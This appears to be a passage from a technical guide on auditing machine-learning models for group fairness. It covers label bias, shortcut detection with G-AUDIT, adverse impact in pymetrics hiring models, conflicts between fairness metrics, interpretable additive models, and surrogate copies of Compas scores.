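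The harm from wrong labels depended on how well the model could tell the groups apart. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the people with certain features are truly positive in both. Mislabeling 20% of group B's positives as negative lowers its recorded share to 48%. If proxies reveal group membership, the best-fitting rule accepts these people in group A and rejects them in group B. If the model can't tell the groups apart, the rule can only fit their average, 54%, and it accepts these people in both groups.

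This matches the last two columns of the table. Flipping all the positive labels produced the largest gaps where proxies were strong, as in the Adult, crime and chest X-ray data. In the Compas and Folktables data, where proxies were weak, the change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Wrong labels can still do harm when the gap is stable, since in both of these datasets they lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group as well. When the researchers deleted the strongest proxies from the Adult and Folktables data one at a time, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap.

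*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports the same pattern in an experiment where 25% of one group's positive images were mislabelled as negative. The resulting models did no significant harm when a classifier scored below 0.9 at telling the groups apart. As the score rose above 0.9, harm to the mislabelled group increased.

### Three measurements of a dataset

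An examiner normally has no clean copy of the data to compare with, so Ceccon and colleagues propose three numbers that the examiner can calculate from the dataset alone.

Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the sample minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the Adult data, 68% of the people are men, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

Proxy strength is the AUROC (the ranking score from the heart study) of a model trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features.

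Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. The analyst trains a model to predict the labels, then averages two differences. The first is the model's AUROC within the advantaged group minus its AUROC within the disadvantaged group. The second is the probability that the model ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, minus the probability that it ranks a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative. Random errors in one group's labels mix its positives with its negatives, which makes them harder to rank correctly and raises the separation difference.

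When Ceccon and colleagues added each fault separately, the number for that fault rose and the other two stayed roughly level in nearly all the datasets. The separation difference barely moved in the Compas data, however. The numbers have no agreed thresholds, so they are mainly useful for comparing datasets. They also can't be used to tell wrong labels from a real difference between groups, because a group whose outcomes are harder to predict will also have a high separation difference.

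Separation difference can miss label bias too. If a panel's prejudice closely follows the recorded features, a model can predict the panel's decisions equally well in both groups, and the difference will be near zero. The St George's program agreed closely with the selectors, so a low separation difference there would have been weak evidence that their decisions were fair. Finding this kind of bias requires comparing the labels with better evidence of the truth, such as a second outcome or a fresh assessment by experts.

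### When a missing group matters

The test samples in this experiment were unaltered random samples of the original data, so they had whatever label errors the original data had. For example, software extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' written reports and may have made mistakes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding errors to labels that may already contain some, and the gaps in the "unaltered" column may be too large or too small.

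The finding about missing groups also depends on the data. If features relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups, a model can learn the relation from either group. In the earlier pass mark example, the two groups needed different pass marks, so a model could not learn group B's pass mark from group A's data, however much of it there was.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They continued training an already trained model on 11 equal-sized samples, in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the added sample contained no older patients or only older patients. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when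 the added sample included none from that source.

Common explanations did not predict which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some gained nothing even though they were rare in the original data or the first model had performed badly on them. How differently the model represented the subgroups internally was a better predictor. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes a decision from that list. Suppose that, among cases with the same label, the probability of finding a list in any given range differs between two subgroups by at most ε. Then the accuracy of any last layer on those cases can differ between the subgroups by at most ε, whatever mix of subgroups the analyst used to train it.

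The converse does not hold, because a model can represent two groups differently and still apply the same rule to both. A patient's sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the chest X-rays in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment, yet removing every woman from the data raised the gap only from 0.01 to 0.06. Alloula and colleagues started with a model trained on a random part of the data, so "0%" means that a subgroup was missing from the later training, not that the model had never been trained on it. The skin result concerns the source of the images, and sources may differ in their cameras as well as their patients.

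An examiner therefore cannot infer much from a group's share of the training sample. A direct test is to train the model with and without that group and compare its accuracy for the group. This requires enough reliable test cases from the group, and Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled cases for testing before using them for training.

### Finding shortcuts before training

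A dataset can also contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but is irrelevant to the question. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, a general practice and one that treated mostly high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one often put a ruler beside the lesion. A model could reduce its errors by associating the ruler or the camera with cancer, and then fail on photographs taken with a phone.

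Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to look for such associations before anyone trains the main model. Their work appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. G-AUDIT measures two properties of each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the clinic (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

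Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The tool calculates it as mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose two clinics each supply half of the images, and 80% of the first clinic's lesions are malignant but only 20% of the second's. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, and the mutual information is 0.28. G-AUDIT then adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

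Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the images, text or records. Even if a clinic is strongly linked to cancer, a model can't use it as a shortcut when nothing in the image identifies the clinic. To measure detectability, the analyst trains a model to predict the attribute, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values on cases held back from training.

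A model might predict the clinic from signs of cancer alone. Where the disease causes what appears in the image, the tool avoids this by training separate attribute models for malignant and benign cases. Where the features cause the outcome, as when a model predicts death from patients' conditions, the tool does not separate cases by outcome. Among people who died, those without a traumatic wound are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the whole population. Analysing each outcome separately would therefore create a false association between the two.

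The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The year an image was taken and its original height and width had the highest utility, about 0.05 each, and a detectability of about 0.87, even though they had resized all the images to the same dimensions. These attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Age had a utility of 0.035 and a detectability of 0.11, and sex had a utility of 0.003. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.42, but its utility was zero.

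A utility of zero means that skin colour gave no information about the malignancy label in this collection. The tool checks only for this source of bias. A model could still be more accurate for one skin colour than another, because accuracy depends on how many images there are of each and on how the disease looks on dark and light skin.

A second test used 5,201 excerpts from medical records, labelled for language that might stigmatise a patient. In two of the three labelling tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This doesn't rule out a racial gap, because specialty can be a proxy for race or sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third test, on 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable shortcuts were missing values. Whether a record contains a test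 result depends partly on whether a doctor ordered the test.

To estimate how much a shortcut could matter, the researchers planted an artificial marker that agreed with the label as strongly as a real attribute did. They trained a model on these data and tested it on cases where the marker indicated the wrong label. AUROC fell by about 0.2 for the skin images and by as much as 0.2 for the intensive care records. These drops are close to a worst case, since the marker was always detectable and always misleading in the test.

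The tool works only with recorded attributes, and it cannot determine which associations are improper, because a true sign of disease also has high utility and high detectability. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to medical experts. Their results are therefore a ranked list of suspected biases to test on the model later.

### Comparing decisions, and what totals hide

Evaluations often don't compare groups. A review led by Shannon Walston of Osaka Metropolitan University found that only 77 of 545 studies of commercial radiology products gave demographic details and analysed subgroups, according to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*.

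The choice of gap to measure depends on how reliable the labels are and which error does the most harm. Equal opportunity suits a diagnosis that doctors can confirm and that is dangerous to miss. In hiring, nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done the job, so an examiner often has only selection rates. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US regulators, a process has adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

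*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to nearly 4.2 million job applications screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants the model did not recommend. The data covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

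Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio between any two groups' rates was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above the passing threshold of 0.8. The company's researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from totals.

Overall selection rates can hide opposite gaps in individual jobs. Suppose two jobs each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and one selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women while the other selects 30% of the men and 60% of the women. Both sexes have an overall selection rate of 45%, yet both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test, and on Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. The affected positions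 received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Had the models recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The company had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games recorded nothing about race. The results come only from the 40% of applicants who reported their race, and they concern recommendations, not final hiring decisions. They do not establish discrimination in the legal sense. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and they could not determine whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. But a measure based on selection rates does not need that information to identify which positions to investigate.

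Separate rates can also miss people whom every model rejects. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found about as many applicants rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce. They then ran 495 of the pymetrics models on 939 applicants and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. But an applicant applying within a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

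### Small groups and many tests

A gap in a small group may be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues tested positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and used the statistic

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

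Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 45%, so their ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But z is only 1.24, meaning that a gap this large would often arise by chance with only 20 Black applicants. With ten times as many applicants in each group and the same rates, z is 3.92. The smaller sample is therefore too small to show whether the model is fair, and an examiner should report the range of gaps that fit the data along with the verdict. Dividing people by both race and sex can uncover gaps that neither division shows alone, but it makes the groups even smaller.

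Testing many positions creates the opposite problem, because some would fail by chance even if no model were biased. Before correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, the 10.6% reported above. The uncorrected figure is also useful, since a regulator may investigate one employer without testing hundreds of others.

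### Why the measures conflict

An examiner who calculates several measures will often find that the rule passes one and fails another. Part of this conflict is simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR, FPR and FDR for the true positive, false positive and false discovery rates. Of everyone in the group, a share p × TPR is qualified and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is unqualified and accepted. The false discovery rate is the unqualified share of those accepted:

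FDR = (1 − p)FPR / [(1 − p)FPR + p·TPR]

The qualified share of those accepted, 1 − FDR, has the same denominator, with p·TPR on top. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

FDR / (1 − FDR) = (1 − p)FPR / (p·TPR)

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR.

At the invented medical school, group A had a base rate of 60%, a false discovery rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%, which matches the group's rate. Group B had a base rate of 40%, the same false discovery rate and a true positive rate of 60%, so the formula gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 10%.

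If two groups have different base rates, then p/(1 − p) differs between them, and the other three terms cannot all be the same if the rule accepts both qualified and unqualified people. Such a rule therefore cannot equalise all three error rates between the groups. The exceptions are a rule whose every acceptance is correct, which may still reject some qualified people, and a useless rule whose every acceptance is wrong. Neither kind of rule can also select both groups at the same rate.

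An examiner can still ask for any two of the three to be equal. The table shows what happens to the third rate when the base rates are 60% and 40%.

| Equal in both groups | Remaining rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 80%, FDR 20% | FPR | 30% | 13% |
| TPR 80%, FPR 30% | FDR | 20% | 36% |
| FPR 10%, FDR 20% | TPR | 27% | 60% |

In the first case, an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. In the second, a larger share of the interviewed applicants are unqualified in group B than in group A. In the third, qualified applicants from group A usually don't get an interview. Choosing between these cases means choosing who bears the errors. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a model can achieve any of these combinations, because that depends on how informative the features are.

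Base rates can differ greatly in practice. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A model with the same true positive rate and the same false discovery rate for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate about three and a half times as high for men as for women.

The arithmetic applies equally to decisions made by people, and it does not make every gap unavoidable. The school's 20-point gap in true positive rates, for example, is not mathematically necessary, because the first row of the table has the same false discovery rate and no such gap. The arithmetic also uses recorded base rates, so if the labels understate how many people in group B are qualified, some of the apparent conflict comes from the labels.

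### Testing with biased labels

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many common measures treat the labels in the test sample as the truth, and that researchers often acknowledge these labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The effect of this bias depends on which labels are wrong. The table compares two ways of wrongly recording some of the qualified applicants in group B at the medical school as unqualified.

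| Group B | Correct labels | Half of all qualified applicants mislabelled, at random | Half of the rejected qualified applicants mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 24/40 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% | 24/32 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 6/60 = 10% | 18/80 = 22.5% | 6/68 = 9% |
| False discovery rate | 6/30 = 20% | 18/30 = 60% | 6/30 = 20% |
| Equal opportunity difference from group A (80%) | 20 points | 20 points | 5 points |

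Random errors do not change the true positive rate but greatly increase the other two error rates. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that if the labels understate one group's qualifications by a constant factor, rules trained under a fairness constraint of equal selection rates or equal true positive rates still satisfy that constraint on the true labels, but rules constrained to have equal false positive rates do not.

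In the last column, the errors affect only people whom the rule also rejects, and three-quarters of the gap disappears. Such errors can occur when the labels come from people with the same bias as the rule, or from a similar model. They are more dangerous than random errors because they make the test result look better than the truth.

Researchers can measure this distortion in medical images, because some collections have two sets of labels. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used 1,506 breast scans in which both experts and a computer program had outlined the tumour. They trained a model to draw the outline, using equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients. They scored its outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by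 the sum of their areas (or volumes, in a three-dimensional scan). A score of 1 is a perfect match.

When its predictions were scored against the experts' outlines, the model got 0.770 for older patients and 0.730 for younger ones, a gap of 0.040. The gap was 0.056, or 40% larger, when the same predictions were scored against the computer's outlines. The computer's outlines were worse for younger patients, so they exaggerated the gap. When the researchers trained a new model on the computer's outlines and scored it against the experts', the gap was 0.066.

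Making the age groups equal in size did not remove the gap. Giving each group the same number of difficult cases also left a gap of 0.036. Younger patients' tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more in size, so their scans may be harder to outline regardless of the labels. The study tested whether each gap differed from zero but not whether the gaps differed from one another, so the increase from 0.040 to 0.066 is less certain than the existence of a gap.

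Biased labels can also make a model appear to become fairer while the gap between groups grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted an increasing share of one group's labels in a set of face photographs. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured with clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

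The choice of labels can also change the result of a significance test. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) examined a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They compared its predictions for 76 scans with experts' outlines and ran 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age. None of the tests was significant. They then compared the same predictions with a second model's outlines, and 11 of the 63 tests became significant, all for age.

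The gap between age groups had shrunk from 2.7 to 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. But both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines and made similar errors, so their outlines agreed closely. The average score rose from 0.897 to 0.973, and the variation within age groups fell by about three quarters. With so little variation, even a trivial gap was statistically significant. Juni and colleagues recommend testing against expert labels, stating where the labels came from, and reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance.

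To check the labels behind a rule that makes decisions about people, an examiner can have independent assessors relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the original labels or the model's output. The sample should include people the rule rejected, because outcomes known only for accepted people can completely hide a gap between groups. If the assessors change more labels in one group than in another, the examiner has found label bias and can recalculate the gaps with the corrected labels.

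## Using a readable model, or a readable copy of an opaque one

If a gap between groups remains after the labels have passed inspection, the examiner needs to know which features produce it. An organisation building a new rule can choose an interpretable model and read the answer from the rule itself. An examiner with an existing opaque rule can train an interpretable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate it, and then read the surrogate. Findings from a surrogate apply to the original only as far as the two agree.

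### One curve for each feature

A generalized additive model (GAM) scores each feature separately and adds up the results. For features x₁ to xₖ it has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where p is the probability of a positive outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve showing how much each value of that feature adds or subtracts. The left side is the log-odds. The model is a points system, like the one at St George's, in which an algorithm sets the points. Logistic regression, an older method, is the special case in which every curve for a numerical feature is a straight line.

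Suppose an admissions model has a constant of −0.4, and an applicant's grades add 1.1. Living in the North district subtracts 0.3, and living in the South adds 0.3. The applicant's total is 0.4 in the North, which corresponds to a 60% probability of admission, and 1.0 in the South, which corresponds to 73%. A stronger applicant with a total of 3.0 in the North would go from 95% to 97% by moving South. The move multiplies both applicants' odds by 1.8, but the first gains 13 percentage points and the second only 2, because the first starts closer to 50%, so the height of a curve can't be read as a gap in admission rates.

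Some effects depend on two features together. To capture them, an analyst can add a term for a pair of features and display it as a heat map. The analyst usually fits the single-feature curves first, then finds the pairs that best explain the remaining errors.

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds each feature's curve from small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in an answer. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The algorithm fits a small tree to the model's current errors using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. It then updates the errors and does the same for the next feature. After going through every feature, it starts again, and it stops when accuracy on held-back cases no longer improves.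 Each feature's curve is the sum of what its trees added. The algorithm repeats this process on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. The spread between those results determines the error bars on each curve.

Taking turns between features affects what the curves show about bias. If a sensitive attribute and a proxy are exact copies, and each tree contributes 1% of its output, each feature ends up with about half of the effect. If the algorithm instead always chose the feature that reduced the error most, a proxy slightly more informative than the attribute would get nearly all of the effect, and the attribute's curve would be almost flat.

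### Reading the curves for bias

The curve for a sensitive attribute shows how the model's output depends directly on that attribute. In a model without paired terms, the difference in the curve's height between two groups is exactly how much the log-odds change when only the attribute changes, and it is the same for everyone.

To measure a proxy's effect on each group, an examiner has to combine its curve with the share of each group at each point along it. In the invented town, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in North. District therefore contributes 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.18 to the average log-odds in group B and +0.18 in group A. This puts group B 0.36 behind, even if group is not an input to the model. Because the model is a sum, an examiner can repeat this for each feature to find where the gap in average log-odds comes from, and the contributions add up exactly to that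 gap.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, a list of if-then rules, included a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The training data recorded deaths under the care patients received, not their risk without it, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made asthmatic patients appear safe.

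The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients. They knew ways to repair the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

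Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten paired terms on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also showed a lower risk for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, the 1990s rule list contained no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns. The additive model was also the most accurate of those compared on this dataset in 2015, with an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

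Testing the model's accuracy on held-back patients could not expose the fault, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it must be repaired before anyone uses it to decide treatment. Insurers want to know what happens to patients under the usual care, and the asthma curve is correct for that purpose.

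An analyst can repair the model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The other curves do not change, so any part of the pattern they contain, for instance in the curve for wheezing, stays in the model. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse by shifting more of the pattern to related features.

The same model shows why a reader needs to know how many cases lie behind each part of a curve. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so the flat curve in that range is not evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. The records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

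### Equally accurate models with different curves

An additive model's curves describe the model exactly, but they may not describe the data well. Chang and colleagues trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets and found that models with similar accuracy could have very different curves. One dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used Compas, a commercial program that scores a person's risk of reoffending. A boosting model that always chose the most informative feature had an almost flat curve for race, while a model built from splines, which are smooth curves, showed a strong effect of race. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.745 and 0.743. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with the time a defendant had spent in jail, while a third model showed no effect of jail time.

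A model that uses few features can fit a racial difference through proxies, which leaves the race curve flat. Someone who had trained only the boosting model might therefore have concluded that the data contained no racial bias. To find bias, Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread their effects over many features, such as the standard explainable boosting machine.

Using fewer features can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from an explainable boosting machine trained on the Adult income data, its loss rose by 5.8% for women, of whom there were more than 10,000, and by 1.5% for men. In the Compas data, removing race raised the loss by 6% for Asian defendants and by 0.1% overall, but there were only 31 Asian defendants. For the 11 Native American defendants, the boosting model that used fewer features did better than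 the standard one.

The explainable boosting machine is not always the best at recovering true patterns. Chang and colleagues generated artificial labels from known curves and measured how closely each algorithm reproduced them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the explainable boosting machine's average worst-case score was 38, while two other additive models scored 54 and 52. Models built from trees sometimes had sudden jumps where the true curve was smooth, while splines could smooth away sudden jumps that were in the data. In intensive care records, for example, analysts had replaced patients' missing values for an oxygen measurement with the average, 332, and most of these patients were relatively healthy. The tree models showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, but the spline smoothed it away and distorted the curve from 300 to 600.

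This disagreement matters less if an examiner only wants to know how a particular additive model makes decisions, because the model's curves show this. To draw conclusions about the data, the examiner should fit several kinds of model and check whether the effect of the sensitive attribute appears in all of them.

### Training a copy

To build a surrogate, the examiner collects a sample of cases with the opaque model's output for each, and trains an interpretable model with those outputs as the labels. The true outcomes play no part, because a good copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes. The examiner then measures fidelity on cases held back from training. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity can be the share of cases in which the two models agree. For scores, a common measure is the mean squared error

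(1/n) × [ (S(x₁) − Ŝ(x₁))² + … + (S(xₙ) − Ŝ(xₙ))² ]

where S is the original score, Ŝ is the copy's score, and lower is better.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) interpreted the copy by comparing it with a second model. They assumed that the examiner cannot run the opaque model on new cases and has only a dataset of people's features, scores and later outcomes. They trained one additive model, the copy, to predict the scores and another, on the same people and features, to predict the outcomes. For each feature, subtracting the outcome model's curve from the copy's curve shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support. The two models have to use the same scale, so for two of the four scores they studied, they first adjusted the scores so that they rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

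Researchers tested the method on scoring rules whose contents they knew. One rule scored whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, giving three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other signs. The copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero to every other feature. Another score, used by the Chicago police, rated people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The police published 16 features of the people they scored and said that the score used only eight. The copy gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex. The model trained on outcomes did give weight to those eight features, so they contained information that the police had left out of the score.

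Tan and colleagues include race and sex in the copy even when the original may not have used them, because the effects of race and sex would otherwise be spread over many correlated features and hard to see. If the copy also includes the features that the original uses, it can reproduce the scores without using race, even when those features are proxies for race. A flat race curve therefore doesn't rule out racial bias through other features, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it does. The Chicago result is good evidence against direct dependence on race, but the scores could still differ greatly between racial groups.

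### What a copy of the Compas score showed

Tan and colleagues had no inside information about Compas and used records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County. The copy and the outcome model treated the number of prior offences almost identically, but they differed on race, sex and age. The copy assigned more risk to African-American defendants and to women, and less to White defendants, than the outcomes supported. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, although they seemed to reoffend the most. Only 3% of the sample was aged between 18 and 20, so the age result is uncertain.

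If uneven policing has biased the records of reoffending, the outcome model overstates Black defendants' risk, and the score is further from the truth than the comparison suggests.

The copy was also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training sample reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. Tan and colleagues suspected that Compas used features missing from the records, and devised a test. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the copy and the outcome model should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for Compas and close to zero for the other three scores.

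If Compas used a feature that was missing from ProPublica's data and that differs between racial groups, the copy could partly reproduce that feature's effect by using race. The race curve therefore shows that scores differed by race among people with the same recorded features, but not that Compas used race.

### Copies that are worse for some groups

High average fidelity, like high overall accuracy, can hide a much lower figure for a small group.

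Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They used additive models and small decision trees to copy neural networks and logistic regressions. They also tested LIME, which explains a decision about one person by fitting a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs for slightly altered versions of that person's record. For the neural networks, the table shows how many percentage points the worst-served group's fidelity fell below the average.

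| Prediction and groups | Additive copy | Tree copy | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult data), by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Passing the US bar exam, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The large gaps for the whole-model copies were all in the bar exam data, which had five racial groups, some of them small. In the other datasets, these copies were nearly as good for the worst-served group as for everyone. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. When the original was a logistic regression, no copy's gap exceeded 3.7 points, perhaps because a simple model is easier to imitate.

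Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how errors in a copy distort a fairness measurement. Write the copy's output as the original's output plus an error. The copy's selection rate in each group is then the original's rate plus the average error in that group, so

copy's parity gap − original's parity gap = average error in group A − average error in group B.

A copy's errors change a group's selection rate only when they don't cancel out within that group. Suppose the original model accepts 50 of 100 people in each group, and the copy disagrees with it about ten people in each. In group A, the copy accepts five people the original rejected and rejects five it accepted. In group B, it rejects ten people the original accepted. The copy therefore accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 10 percentage points that the original doesn't have. Its fidelity, the share of its decisions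 that match the original's, is still 90% in both groups. An examiner should therefore check fidelity and also compare the copy's selection rate with the original's in each group.

The gaps were hard to correct. Giving each group equal weight when training the tree copies did not help in most datasets, and it made the gap much larger for one of the intensive care models. Training LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets. The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who relied on these explanations, and estimated that fidelity gaps could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. That estimate depends on assumptions about human behaviour taken from studies of a different task.

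### Why fidelity differs between groups

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues tested which properties of the data cause these gaps. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and varied one property at a time, such as the disadvantaged group's share of the training sample or how well its training cases covered the range of people in the test. They tested only LIME, so the results may not carry over to copies of a whole model.

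The fidelity gap between groups was by far the largest when a feature related to the outcome differently in each group, as in the pass mark example, where the same test score meant different things in groups A and B. When this difference was large, LIME's fidelity to a neural network trained without the sensitive attribute differed by 27.6 percentage points between the groups. With the attribute included, the gap was 5.9 points. Poor coverage of the disadvantaged group caused gaps of up to about 4.5 points, while that group's small share of the sample or a missing feature caused gaps of at most 1.6 points.

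The largest gap may have arisen because the other two features in the simulation together almost revealed each person's group. A network that wasn't given the attribute could still learn a different rule for each group, with a sharp change between them, and a straight-line explanation fits poorly near such a change. Logistic regression can't learn such a rule from those features, and its gap in the same data was only 0.04 points.

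Results on real data did not always match the simulations. In the Adult data, where working hours relate to income differently for men and women, leaving out sex slightly reduced the gap for neural networks, from 7.8 to 6.7 points. The simulations identify possible causes, but an examiner cannot tell from them which one is at work in a given dataset, and so still has to measure fidelity separately for each group.

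### Proving that an attribute cannot change a decision

Some opaque models have a structure that a computer can check exhaustively, without a readable copy. A random forest may have too many branches for a person to follow, but each branch is a simple comparison, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2022) uses this structure to find the conditions under which changing a sensitive attribute cannot change the decision. Tests like Collier's at St George's can find a case of discrimination but cannot prove there are no others.

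The thresholds in the trees divide all possible applicants into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every feature. The program first finds a set of boxes that contains everyone whose decision could change with sex. It then searches for short conditions that exclude all of those boxes, starting with conditions on a single feature and combining them only where necessary.

Suppose sex could matter for loans of €1,000 to €5,000 repaid over three to eight years, and for loans of €4,000 to €7,000 repaid over two to six years. Any one of four simple conditions puts a loan outside both boxes: an amount below €1,000, an amount above €7,000, a term under two years, or a term over eight. The program then tries pairs of conditions. A loan above €5,000 with a term over six years is outside both boxes, as is a loan below €4,000 with a term under three years. Together, these six rules cover every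 loan outside the two boxes.

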